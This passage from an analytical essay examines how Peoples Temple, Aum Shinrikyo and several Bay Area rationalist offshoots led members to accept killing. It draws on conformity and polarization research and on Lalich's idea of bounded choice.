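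Miller finally asked Jones whether he wanted to see John Stoen, the boy in the custody dispute, die. The crowd erupted, and Jones's wife, Marceline, seems to have accused Miller of suggesting that Jones loved John more than the other children. Miller said she had named John because he was young. She complained that people became hostile when anyone offered a different idea. Jones said that he wasn't hostile and that her life was precious to him. After a long pause, Miller said she had nothing more to say.

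Jones let Miller speak for much longer than a crude dictator would have. This made the meeting look like a debate in which the residents had heard the alternative and rejected it. Miller could still judge what Jones was proposing, even though she was loyal to him and accepted much of the Temple's outlook. She called him "Dad", reminded him how many people he had saved, and wanted to fly to a communist country.

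Racial equality, the Temple's founding value, was also used against Miller. Jones told the crowd that the people who had walked out that day were mostly white. An elderly black woman then said that she had once felt as Miller did, but that these departures had broken her heart and they might as well end it now. By Howard and colleagues' count, fourteen white residents and twelve black residents had left, but neither Jones nor the woman knew about the eleven black residents in the jungle. Because she believed in equality, she grieved over the departures as a racial betrayal, and her grief rested partly on a false count.

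### One dissenter in a room

Solomon Asch's experiments are the best-known evidence of how hard it is to object alone, and of how much a second objector can help. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a version in which a student sat with a group of others and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People doing this alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. But the other students in the group were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. On those trials, the 123 real subjects agreed with the group 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

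Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and the rate stayed at about that level even with fifteen. Unanimity mattered far more than the size of the group. With one partner who answered correctly, subjects made only a quarter as many errors, which would be about 9%. Errors also fell to 9% when a dissenter gave an answer further from the truth than the majority's.

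Asch also tested what happened when subjects lost their partner. When the partner joined the majority after six trials, subjects soon conformed about as often as those who had never had a partner. When he left the room for an appointment instead, errors rose less, and some of his influence lasted.

Miller was the partner for anyone in the pavilion who privately agreed with her, but nobody on the tape backed her. The one woman who admitted to having shared her feelings sided with Jones. The recording has many pauses, though, so it may be missing other objections. Asch's students risked nothing worse than embarrassment, so his figures cannot be used to estimate how many people a second objector would have swayed.

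When he interviewed the participants afterwards, he found both belief and compliance among those who had yielded. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the majority was right. Others went along even though they suspected that the majority was just following the first speaker. All of them underestimated how often they had yielded.

The basic result has held up well. In *The power of social influence*, a 2023 replication at the University of Bern, Franzen and Mader placed each of 210 students with five confederates. The error rate was 33%, and 25% when students earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. The entry *Studies of independence and conformity* in FORRT's online atlas of replications also lists a 2019 study from Bosnia and Herzegovina with a rate of 35.4%.

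Franzen and Mader then asked five political questions. When the confederates all said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects agreed, compared with 29% when they all said the opposite. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader consider very close to the result for lines. But the gap compares subjects pushed in opposite directions, and nobody answered without pressure, so the effect of one unanimous group was probably smaller. The subjects were strangers to one another and did not have an ally in any condition. The Bern results support Asch's finding about majorities but do not test his finding about partners.

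### How far people chose to die

Roughly 300 of the dead were under 18 and did not choose to die, which is enough to make "mass suicide" a poor name for what happened. Many of the adults were old and could not have run into the jungle. *Q042 Transcript, Mark Lane* (1982), an excerpt from a book by the Temple's lawyer, describes scores of guards with guns and crossbows surrounding an audience made up largely of black children, women and elderly people. Lane was in Jonestown that day but not in the pavilion, and he had reason to play down his clients' willingness, but several eyewitnesses also described armed guards.

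Very few people got away once the meeting had begun. A few lived because the leadership had sent them away on errands. Odell Rhodes and Stanley Clayton escaped, and two elderly residents, Grover Davis and Hyacinth Thrash, survived without being found. Counting these four and the 26 who had left earlier in the day, about one resident in thirty got out, or tried to, on their own initiative. More must have wanted to, but nobody can say how many. Some adults died by force, and examiners did too few autopsies to establish how many.

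Others died willingly, as far as anyone can tell from a recording. Irene Edwards told the people who were crying that they should rejoice, and said she had never felt better than in Jonestown. Another woman said she had never wanted to live if Jones died. They spoke in front of Jones and his guards, to a crowd that had just shouted Miller down, but nobody had required them to sound so fervent. *Q 875 Makes Case for Murder* concludes that this was probably a planned mass murder in which some people willingly took part. That description fits the evidence better than "suicide" or "murder" alone.

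Even willing members may have acted mainly on false beliefs. One man thanked Jones because otherwise, he said, the soldiers would massacre the children. A parent who was certain of this might agree to a gentler death out of ordinary love. But the same man also said that any children the soldiers captured would grow up as "dummies" instead of as socialists like Jones. Correcting his belief about the massacre would not have removed this second reason. He had come to value a child's life less than the child's loyalty to the cause, a change in values that contradicted the Temple's promise to care for children.

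Events in Georgetown suggest that being in the pavilion mattered a great deal. The order to die reached the Temple's house there by radio. Sharon Amos, a loyal aide, obeyed it, and she and her three children died. Dozens of other members in the city did not obey, including sons of Jones who were there with the settlement's basketball team. Members in San Francisco also stayed alive. The survivors had taken most of the same steps as those in Jonestown, but they had no crowd or guards around them and could talk to outsiders. They may also have been less devoted to Jones or less dependent on him to begin with, so the comparison is only suggestive.

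### What survivors valued afterwards

Nobody can know what most of the dead would have thought a year later. The survivors are mainly people who had left, fled, or happened to be elsewhere, and they probably include few of the people the Temple had changed most. Michael Prokes, one of the men the leadership sent away that evening, may have been an exception. In March 1979 he defended the Temple to reporters in a California motel, then killed himself.

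Many others turned against Jones but kept the ideals that had brought them to him. Tim Carter, who left Jonestown with Prokes and whose wife and baby son died there, has insisted ever since that the deaths there were murder. Laura Johnston Kohl, who was in Georgetown that day, spent years in another commune, Synanon, and later became a schoolteacher and a Quaker. She spoke publicly about the Temple until her death in 2019, and still believed in the integrated community she had hoped to build in Guyana.

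## Aum Shinrikyo and a doctrine that justified killing

Shoko Asahara, who founded the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, taught some of his disciples that killing a person could be a kindness to the victim. Jim Jones had made a similar claim at Jonestown, where he told his followers that death would spare their children something worse. On the morning of 20 March 1995, five of these disciples of Asahara released the nerve agent sarin on three lines of the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring at least 1,000. One of the five, Ikuo Hayashi, was a heart surgeon, and the other four had studied physics or engineering.

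Asahara was an acupuncturist who had failed the entrance examination for the University of Tokyo. In February 1984 he opened a yoga centre in Tokyo with about fifteen followers. By early 1995 Aum claimed about 10,000 members in Japan, of whom more than 1,100 had given up ordinary life to live in its communes. Three-quarters of the commune members were in their twenties or thirties. *In the Wake of Aum* (Shimazono, 1995) uses the group's books, sermons and magazines to trace how its teaching changed over those eleven years.

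### From yoga classes to nuclear shelters

Early on, Asahara taught that worldly pleasures wear out. In his example, a foolish man eats oranges until he tires of them, moves on to apples, and goes through cars and women in the same way, while a wise man notices the pattern and stops wanting any of them. Asahara promised to lead people like the wise man to *gedatsu*, or emancipation, a state of absolute freedom and happiness. An early stage on the way was awakening *kundalini*, an energy that supposedly rises from the base of the spine to the top of the head.

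The next step after kundalini was unclear. Disciples who had given up their families and property expected quick progress but had no way to measure it. Asahara added further stages and announced who had reached them, so disciples depended on him to learn the state of their own minds.

Asahara's plans for the world were optimistic at first. A 1988 pamphlet proposed self-sufficient "Lotus Villages" with their own schools, medical care and research facilities, and invited readers to help the world avoid disaster. Aum met opposition in 1989, when a lawyer, Tsutsumi Sakamoto, took up the complaints of members' families and a national magazine ran a series called "Aum Shinrikyo's Insanity". That November, Aum members broke into Sakamoto's home at night and murdered him, his wife and their 14-month-old son. In February 1990 Aum ran 25 candidates for parliament, and all lost. By May, Asahara was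 telling followers that they could do nothing to prevent Armageddon and that Aum was preparing a refuge for up to 2,000 people.

Contact with outsiders did little to stop this. The Tokyo authorities legally recognized Aum as a religious body in August 1989. When police arrested three of its leaders during a land dispute in 1990, public sympathy for the group grew, and several scholars of religion took its side. The following year, many television viewers thought it had won a debate with a rival religion. Outsiders can correct a group only if they know what it is doing, and Aum hid its killings even from most of its members.

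Meanwhile people were leaving the communes, and too few volunteers were replacing them. Shimazono suggests that the leaders returned to prophecies of war in late 1992 to restore a sense of purpose, though he admits this is largely conjecture. In spring 1994 Aum began claiming that someone was attacking its buildings with poison gas. That year it also kidnapped and drugged outsiders, and when members tried to leave, it locked them in small cells and called this ascetic practice.

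### Charismatic authority

Weber distinguished three reasons why people accept a leader's power as legitimate: custom, the office he holds under agreed rules, and his charisma. Precedent and rules don't limit a charismatic leader's power, but that power is unstable because he has to keep proving himself. If he fails to do so for long, or if his followers don't benefit, his authority is likely to disappear.

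Asahara offered many proofs of his power. In 1985 he told an occult magazine that he had levitated. He said that the god Shiva had appeared to him on a beach that year and appointed him to lead the armies of the gods. He also claimed that he could pass on his power physically. Japan's Ministry of Justice (法務省) reports in *地下鉄サリン事件から30年、オウム真理教の現在* that Aum sold his hairs at ¥1,000 each, to carry as charms or boil and drink, and his used bathwater at ¥20,000 to ¥30,000 a cup. One member reported feeling strong energy from the bathwater after one mouthful.

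Asahara's foremost disciple, Hisako Ishii, said in 1990 that "the Master knows me better than I know myself". Some members repeated a pledge of loyalty for sixteen to twenty hours a day while holding his image in mind. Shimazono notes that worship of a leader is common in Japan's new religions and becomes truly dangerous only when nothing checks the leader's power. Independent branches and friendships among believers often provide that check. Aum's members focused on their own inner progress and had weak ties to one another, and Asahara could supervise each commune member directly. In the Chinese revolutionary colleges, fellow students did most of the reforming, whereas Aum relied much more on each member's bond with Asahara.

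### How compassion came to permit killing

In a 1987 book, Asahara asked readers to imagine seeing a stranger carried to an ambulance. He said they would check that it wasn't their father or mother and then walk on. But he argued that everyone has lived countless lives, so any stranger may once have been their parent and they should love the stranger as one. This demanding form of compassion extended ordinary concern for family to strangers, and it gave nobody permission to hurt anyone.

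Equanimity, which in that book meant loving all creatures equally, later became "holy detachment". By 1992 Asahara was teaching that present happiness and sadness are phantoms from past lives, and that anyone who wants to save all souls must be unconcerned with his own pleasure or suffering. A disciple who felt horror at something he had to do could now regard the feeling as attachment, a spiritual fault. He still aimed to save others, but he no longer took his own distress as a sign that he might be harming them.

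Aum also taught that suffering removes bad karma, the burden of a person's past misdeeds. By this reasoning, a teacher could help a disciple by making him suffer. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE* records that around September 1988 Asahara, frustrated by some disciples' lack of progress, began beating reluctant members, including his wife.

Whether an ordeal would help someone depended on that person's karma, which only an enlightened teacher could see, so disciples had to trust the guru's judgment over their own. The Justice Ministry describes a practice called *mahamudra*, in which disciples gave up their own will and carried out Asahara's orders blindly. He wanted them to become "clones" who saw and thought exactly as he did. By this stage, disciples were to consider an act compassionate if Asahara said it would help, even if they could not see how.

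The last step used the word *poa*, a Tibetan Buddhist term for transferring a person's consciousness to a higher state, especially at death. Aum called its funeral service the Poa System. In late 1988 a member died of heart failure during cold-water exercises meant to purify him. Fair Observer explains that Asahara and his closest disciples secretly cremated the body because they feared the news would discredit his methods and endanger Aum's legal status. The death and the cover-up upset the dead man's friend Shuji Taguchi, who spoke of leaving. When interrogated and threatened, he admitted he had thought of killing Asahara. According to Apologetics Index, Asahara made clear that Taguchi should be "poa'd", and five disciples strangled him in a small cell in February 1989.

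Lifton calls this a doctrine of "altruistic murder" in a passage that Apologetics Index reproduces. The doctrine holds that an enlightened teacher who has a man killed gives him a better rebirth. If the man opposed Aum, his death also stops him from earning more bad karma that way. The killer could therefore claim to feel the same compassion for his victim that the 1987 book had asked readers to feel for a stranger on a stretcher.

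These ideas did not appear one at a time. The text on holy detachment, for instance, is later than the first murder. It is hard to know whether the doctrine led to the killing or excused it afterwards. The Justice Ministry quotes a sermon of January 1987 in which Asahara, speaking as an ideal devotee, says that he would die for his guru and even kill for him, so the teaching seems to have included some readiness to kill before anyone had died. The claim that killing benefits the victim is harder to date, but the timeline puts it at about September 1988, close to when Asahara first had a death to hide. Shimazono, writing soon after the subway attack, could only infer that Aum had secretly taught it.

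Aum's disciples had learned to suppress pity, which is part of caring about someone, so they were not just mistaken about rebirth, as a disciple who still cared about strangers might have been. They also let Asahara decide what compassion required in each case, which is application capture. Much of the argument for killing depended on trust in what Asahara claimed to see. Aum differed in this from groups whose members argue one another into extreme conclusions without a dominant leader.

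### A doctrine that absorbed every objection

Aum gave new members a tape to listen to that included the line "My doubts are illusions caused by earthly desire". If a doubt returned, they were to chant and train their memory for the truth. This fits Lifton's theme of doctrine over person, because a doubt could count only as evidence of a fault in the doubter.

Aum dealt with other objections in the same way. It treated outside criticism as the work of evil forces, so hostile newspaper coverage seemed to confirm what Asahara had said about the world. Even his harshness could count in his favour. One disciple said that a guru seems warm from a distance and burning hot close up, and that the heat came from his loving wish to raise people higher. Nor could anyone check whether *poa* had helped the victim in his next life.

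The teaching justified killing Aum's enemies better than it justified killing commuters. Sakurai explains that killing an opponent earned merit because it kept him from the evil of criticising Aum, but the subway passengers had not criticised Aum. Asahara also had a practical reason for the attack. Police suspected Aum of a sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, and he wanted to obstruct their investigation. The police still raided Aum two days after the subway attack.

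Lifton gave a more religious explanation in an interview with Tricycle, saying that Aum hoped to cleanse the world by destroying it. He said the idea was mainly Asahara's, but that Asahara's followers embraced it. Both explanations may be right, since a leader can order a killing to protect himself while his disciples sincerely believe it rescues the victim. If Asahara alone could see who would benefit from dying, the doctrine could justify any death that was useful to him.

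### Why scientists and doctors took part

Aum described itself partly in the language of technology. Asahara had belonged to another new religion, Agonshu, whose founder wrote of "psychic powers provided by science". Asahara spoke of inputting "data" about the truth into the mind, and he lectured at several prestigious universities in 1992. His exercises could also look like experiments, because his books described what students would feel and some then felt it. Kenichi Hirose, a physicist who took part in the attack, later wrote that he was convinced by experiencing the awakening of kundalini soon after reading Asahara's books. His experience was good evidence that the exercises could produce strong sensations, but very weak evidence that Asahara could see other people's karma.

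Aum also offered educated people a purpose. For the second part of *Underground*, the novelist Haruki Murakami interviewed eight current and former members, none of whom had taken part in the attack. He suggests graduates who joined wanted to use their training for something more meaningful than an ordinary career. In his view, members handed over their sense of self to Asahara and received a story about the world in return. Shimazono thinks a teaching of withdrawal appealed to young people who were tired of affluent society.

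Lifton, in *Destroying the World to Save It*, describes how Aum recruited scientists, and an organisation that wants technical work done will give it to people with technical skills. The education of the five attackers therefore does not show that scientists are easy to convert. To know whether graduates were more vulnerable than others, one would have to compare their share of Aum's membership with their share of the young people it approached. But the attackers' training did not protect them. A physicist may be very good at testing claims about matter and still have no way to test a claim about rebirth, particularly if he has come to regard his doubts as a fault.

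### Bounded choice

Lalich developed the idea of *bounded choice* from her study of Heaven's Gate and her own years in the Democratic Workers Party. It explains how a sincere member can freely choose something she would once have found unthinkable. Four things combine to produce it: a charismatic leader, a belief system that explains everything and promises personal transformation, a set of rules, and constant social influence from leaders and fellow members. The member still makes real decisions, but the group has already narrowed her options, and she judges them by its standards.

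When Asahara's deputies told a disciple to release sarin, he could obey and think he was serving everyone's salvation. He could also refuse, but under the doctrine, refusing would prove his attachment and ruin years of practice. Refusing simply because the act was murder would have required him to trust a moral sense he had spent years learning to ignore.

In Murakami's account, Hayashi noticed a woman sitting opposite him on the train and realised that she would die unless she got off first, but he went ahead with the attack. He understood what he was about to do, which is hard to reconcile with the popular picture of a brainwashed robot. Bounded choice better explains how he could see the harm, feel it, and still think he had no acceptable alternative.

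Fear also made it harder for disciples to refuse orders or leave. Sakurai finds evidence of both deluded conviction and fear of Asahara in the trials. Anyone who knew about Taguchi's death knew that a member who wanted to leave could be killed. The same disciple may have acted from conviction at some times and from fear at others. Those who had already killed had a further reason to keep believing in *poa*, because giving it up would mean accepting that they were murderers.

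The defendants had good reason to stress Asahara's control over them, because many faced the death penalty. Hayashi, who confessed early and renounced Aum, received a life sentence, while the other four men who released the sarin were sentenced to death. Their testimony may still be true, and Aum's publications, printed before anyone faced trial, support what they said about obedience and doubt. The publications are less useful for establishing what a particular man felt on the train.

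Lalich's theory is better at explaining what members did than at predicting what they will do. It can be used to explain obedience as a bounded choice and departure as a sign that the group had not completely closed off a member's options. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure how narrow members' options were and then predict who would refuse. The departures from Aum's communes in the early 1990s show that even people who had given up their former lives for the group could still choose to leave. Bounded choice does not excuse those who stayed and killed, and the Japanese courts held them responsible.

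### What lasted after the arrests

Japan hanged Asahara and six of his former senior followers on 6 July 2018. クリスチャントゥデイ's *オウム元幹部、残りの死刑囚6人も刑執行* (2018) reports that Japan executed the remaining six condemned members on 26 July. Most ordinary members had left long before the executions, but almost all the people Murakami interviewed told him they did not regret joining. He thought this was because they had found a purity of purpose in Aum that they could not find elsewhere.

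About 1,600 people remained in Aum's successor groups in January 2025, after membership had held fairly steady at 1,650, according to the Justice Ministry's *危険な体質を保持するオウム真理教*. That is roughly a sixth of the membership Aum claimed in 1995. The largest group is Aleph. A smaller one, which officials call "Yamada's group", broke away from it in 2015. Both openly profess absolute devotion to Asahara and display his portrait. Aum's former spokesman Fumihiro Joyu, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, leads the third group, Hikari no Wa ("Circle of Light"). He says he has broken with Asahara and that believing in Aum's doctrine was a complete mistake.

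The Public Security Intelligence Agency, the branch of the ministry that monitors the groups, does not believe Joyu. It points out that Hikari no Wa still displays images of Buddhist figures whom he identified with Asahara in 2006 and 2007. Those statements are evidence for its view, but they date from before or around the time the group was founded, and he could have changed his mind in the nineteen years since. The agency also has an institutional interest in finding that the danger continues.

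Many of the members who live as renunciants joined before the sarin attacks and have stayed through the trials, the executions and three decades of public hatred. This suggests a lasting attachment, but they may also have stayed because leaving is hard. Someone who entered a commune at 25 and is now almost 60 may have no career or family to return to. The agency says the groups promote conspiracy theories that deny Asahara's part in the crimes. If members openly thought of the killings as compassionate, they would not need to deny that he ordered them. The denial may let them keep their faith in him without accepting the murders, or it may be meant for the public.

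Weber expected followers to try to preserve a leader's charisma after he was gone, sometimes by treating it as hereditary. Asahara named his second son as a successor in 1996, when the boy was about two. The agency says the son has called himself guru since about 2014 and has secretly directed Aleph's finances and appointments, which he denies. Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader’s 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026) reports that he has sued the government over an attempted inspection of his home and says he does not believe in Aum and has never belonged to Aleph.

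Officials have monitored the groups since January 2000 under a law passed to deal with Aum. The groups must report their members and assets every three months, and inspectors may enter their buildings. Aleph is under further restrictions because it has repeatedly filed incomplete reports. In *決定の概要* (2026), the Public Security Examination Commission (公安審査委員会) barred Aleph for six months, starting 21 September 2026, from accepting gifts and from using all or part of 15 sites.

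The surveillance order expires on 31 January 2027. On 2 November 2026 the agency asked the commission to renew it for a ninth time, as 日本時事新聞's *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求* (2026) reports. Inspectors had carried out 106 inspections since the last renewal, in January 2024. At an Aleph building in Yokohama in October 2026, they found photographs of Asahara and a large stock of teaching materials containing his sermons.

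## Breakaway groups around the Bay Area rationalist community

Members of some small groups that formed around San Francisco in the 2010s talked one another into conclusions that few of them would have accepted at the start. They relied much more on argument than Asahara's disciples, who trusted him to see what they could not. The groups grew out of the rationalist community, which formed around the Sequences, a series of essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about how to think more clearly. Rationalists try to act on their conclusions even when these are unusual, and many expect AI to drive humanity extinct unless people make heroic efforts to prevent it.

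In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan writes that most of the community works well, but that it has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and that some of these groups did serious harm. Brennan, who is also a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with them. Some knew Brennan personally, including exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. They probably said more than they would have told a stranger, but these ties may also have affected whom Brennan believed. The essay doesn't count the groups that turned out fine, so it cannot show that rationalist groups go wrong more often than others. One interviewee suspected that they don't, and that their failures are just more interesting to talk about.

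### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its Connection Theory was supposed to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. Researchers drew diagrams of these connections for individual people, which they called "charting". They also used "belief reporting", in which a person firmly resolved to tell the truth and then said what she "really" believed.

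These exercises could change what people wanted without anyone having to tell them what to say. Someone who reported that she did not love her partner might leave him, even if she had only been irritated with him that day. This is close to value capture in Nguyen's sense, since she lives by one simple statement instead of her more complicated feelings.

Researchers also held "debugging" sessions, in which one person examined another's mind for six hours or more. Former members told Brennan that Leverage had no single wrongdoer and that in the worst teams everyone was both victim and perpetrator. A trainer who broke someone down during the day might lie awake with panic attacks from her own sessions.

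Researchers at Leverage noticed that Connection Theory left a lot out, and some turned to bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through fleeting facial expressions and other signals that people don't consciously notice. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time, many of them came to believe that the occult was a real and powerful way to manipulate the subconscious. People had to work around their colleagues' beliefs about demons and magic even to decide whose turn it was to pick up the groceries. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

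The early steps are reasonable, since people do pick up moods from each other's faces. An outsider might have asked for a test before going further, such as whether two researchers who examined the same person separately would find the same demon, but few outsiders were around to ask. The researchers lived together, at first to save money, and mostly dated and socialised within the group. Leverage took care of their meals, transport and mail, and looked after them when a session caused a breakdown. At rationalist parties they had to defend or apologise for their employer, so they went less often. Teams also kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier teams could not correct the others. Some teams began to suspect sabotage.

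Much of the researchers' isolation at Leverage came about by accident, and nobody there held their passports, as the Temple held its members' passports in Jonestown. The isolation still made it harder to leave, because a researcher who resigned could lose her job, home, friends and therapist in the same week. Some who left found that they could not cope on their own.

Other people had good experiences. Olli Payne attended a workshop in June 2018 run by Paradigm, an organisation connected with Leverage, and found its tools incredibly useful. He worked at Paradigm from August 2019 to April 2020. His account is compatible with the worse ones, since the teams differed greatly and knew little about one another.

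Leverage teams with a practical goal, such as the one that helped launch a cryptocurrency called Reserve, were usually healthier than teams that spent ten hours at a time on Connection Theory. A programmer finds out fairly soon whether her code runs, but a researcher with a theory about her colleague's hidden motives can check it only by asking the colleague, who has learned the same theory. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches rationalist techniques, also works on people's minds, but Brennan does not think it ever became as troubled as Leverage. It mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that did not seem to help.

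### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

*Group polarization* is the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after discussing a question than before. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested it in Colorado in 2005 with 63 people in ten small groups. Five groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and five from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Each group discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and a treaty on global warming. Participants gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussions.

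On all three questions, the Boulder groups became more liberal on average and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike. The final answers were anonymous, which gave people little reason to pretend, so most of the change was probably sincere.

Polarization can happen even when everyone is honest and listens carefully. Suppose six people are discussing a proposal, and each knows three reasons for it and one against. If their reasons in favour are all different but their objection is the same, by the end each knows eighteen reasons for the proposal and only one against. All six have learned something and become more confident. A seventh like-minded member would have made the result more lopsided. A visitor who knew five other objections could have changed it.

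People also compare themselves with those around them, so a woman who thinks of herself as unusually committed may take a stronger position when she discovers that everyone else is just as committed. Agreement makes people more confident too, even when they all got their opinion from the same source, as the followers of Nguyen's Guru Jane did.

The Colorado participants were strangers who met once, so the experiment cannot show how extreme a group might become over several years. Discussion might have less effect over time, because people who have heard all of each other's arguments learn little from talking further. But a group that keeps inventing theories also keeps producing new arguments. If the doubters leave, each discussion also starts from a more extreme average opinion than the last.

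An outsider's objection can be wrong. Rationalists reached correct views about COVID-19 while many people were still saying that masks did not work, and they were among the first to warn about AI. They would have done worse in both cases by deferring to conventional opinion. Brennan observes that rationalists have been most clearly right about events in the world rather than about human nature. People who are wrong about a pandemic eventually find out as it unfolds, but a group can be wrong about its members' motives for years.

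### An argument for giving everything to one man

Brent Dill led Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose beliefs drew on the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*. Brennan describes him as an alleged rapist. Dill persuaded some of his followers that he was an extraordinary genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

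1. People should do whatever does the most good overall.
2. A few exceptionally able people can do far more good than anyone else.
3. Dill is one of them.
4. Only depression is holding him back.
5. His followers can cure it if they give him enough time, money, emotional support and sex.
6. The good he will then do outweighs any cost to them, so they should give him whatever it takes.

The first step is a simple form of consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong. Many rationalists and philosophers hold some version of it. Most people would accept the second step if they were thinking of the inventor of a vaccine. An outsider would have stopped the argument at the third step by asking what Dill had achieved so far. The fifth step is nearly as weak, since devoted friends often fail to cure depression.

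The argument's length is also a reason to doubt it. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier steps are right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

With high enough stakes, though, doubt alone may not protect a follower. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that Dill is such a genius, a 50% chance that only depression is holding him back if he is, and a 5% chance that she could cure it. The chance that all three are true is

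0.01 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00025,

or 1 in 4,000. If a healthy Dill would save a million lives, her help is still worth 250 lives on average, which seems to justify almost any sacrifice. One mistake here is to consider only Dill. There are many other depressed people who might be just as gifted, and her money would probably do more good at a charity whose results someone has measured. The figure of a million lives also rests on Dill's own opinion of himself. Friends outside the camp could have pointed out both problems over dinner.

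Brennan recommends a cruder safeguard of "ethical injunctions", or things a person will not do even when she has a really good argument for doing them. These would sometimes stop her from doing something right, but they work even when she cannot find the flaw in the argument, which is when she most needs protection.

When a follower objected to Dill's behaviour, Dill would ask a few of the others what they thought. If three said he was wrong and the fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth to talk to the objector. The objector would then hear a friend sincerely defend Dill and never learn that three others shared her view. If each follower had only a 25% chance of siding with Dill, independently of the others, he would still find at least one supporter among four about 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). In Asch's experiments, a single partner was enough to prevent most errors, and Dill's method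 kept such partners apart.

Dill also taught that people do everything for hidden, selfish reasons. When someone outside Black Lotus was popular or respected, he pointed out, or invented, ways that person exploited the weak. This gave followers a reason to distrust outsiders before any outsider had criticised him. He had much more control than anyone at Leverage, but followers who accepted his argument could still feel they were acting on their own principles.

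### The Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizian" for a loose group around Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz. Its members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. Authorities describe LaSota as the leader, according to the Associated Press report *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (WTOP News, 2026). Her lawyers say she avoids the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult.

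*The Leader of the Zizian Cult Is a Failed Computer Scientist* (Tisdale, 2025) reports that police arrested four members of the group in 2019 for blocking the exits at a Center for Applied Rationality retreat. Members later lived in vehicles on land that Curtis Lind owned in Vallejo, California.

Members of the group had argued for years for an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. They concluded that a person should always escalate when threatened. The familiar argument for deterrence gives this some support, since people may stop threatening someone who is certain to fight back. But the policy deters only people who know about it and believe it. A landlord who wants his rent has probably never heard of it, so escalating against him starts the fight the policy was supposed to prevent. An outsider could have pointed this out without knowing any decision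 theory.

Brennan and the interviewees are sure that this belief caused the violence linked to the group. As evidence, Brennan cites Maximilian Snyder, who is accused of murdering Lind and seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. Nobody could have deprived him of sleep or threatened him through a blog. If the accusation is true, he may have been persuaded by argument alone, or he may already have been inclined to violence and found a justification for it in the blog. The group has no former members, and its members tend to cut themselves off from old friends, so Brennan admits that any account of what happens inside it is speculative.

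In February 2026, seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states and none had stood trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. The table lists the charges over the six deaths that authorities have linked to the group. The California charges come from Head Topics' *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book*, a news aggregator's summary.

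| Who died | Charges | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member, whom Lind killed during an alleged attack on him in California, November 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham: her murder and the attempted murder of Lind | Both pleaded not guilty |
| Rita and Richard Zajko, Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Their daughter Michelle Zajko: murder, burglary and conspiracy | She denies killing them |
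| Curtis Lind, California, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder: murder | He pleaded not guilty |
| David Maland, a border agent, Vermont, 20 January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut: murder | Youngblut pleaded not guilty |
| Felix Bauckholt, Youngblut's companion, whom border agents shot in the same incident | None reported | |

Youngblut could face the death penalty. According to court records, Youngblut got out of the car during a traffic stop and fired at the agents without warning. The defence questions the official account of what led up to this. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) describes a motion saying that the agents already knew Bauckholt's visa was valid, and that more than thirty minutes after stopping the car, they decided to remove the pair by force on suspicion of smuggling people. If so, fear could explain the shooting at least as well as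 a theory about escalation. Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 28 September 2026, the first in more than a year, the judge said the government was sharing its evidence too slowly. She set the next hearing for 23 November.

Prosecutors charged Zajko with first-degree murder in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026). She has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. She also faces a federal charge of lying to a gun dealer in Vermont, in connection with guns used in the shooting there.

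LaSota faces a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive. The most recent reports on her case, *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* and *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*, are by the conservative activist Andy Ngo, who is openly hostile to the group, so they need confirmation. Ngo writes that LaSota pleaded not guilty, that prosecutors have not charged her with any of the killings, and that on 24 November 2026 a federal judge refused to release her before trial.

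### Whether the groups attracted people already in trouble

A rival explanation is that these groups attracted people who were already isolated or unwell, and did not change them much. Brennan reports that most members of the dysfunctional groups were in precarious positions, for example because they were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or barely able to pay for somewhere to sleep. Transgender people were especially likely to join, often because their families had cut them off and a group that accepted them felt safe. The Sequences also seem to promise a way of thinking that will solve all of a reader's problems, which appeals most to people with serious problems.

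Mike Blume's history suggests that this explanation is incomplete. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. At Benton House people learned to drive, found programming jobs and played games that tested their judgment. Blume became less depressed and now works as a programmer. He had the same troubles and the same sense of enormous stakes as many members of the other groups, but his housemates helped him become more independent.

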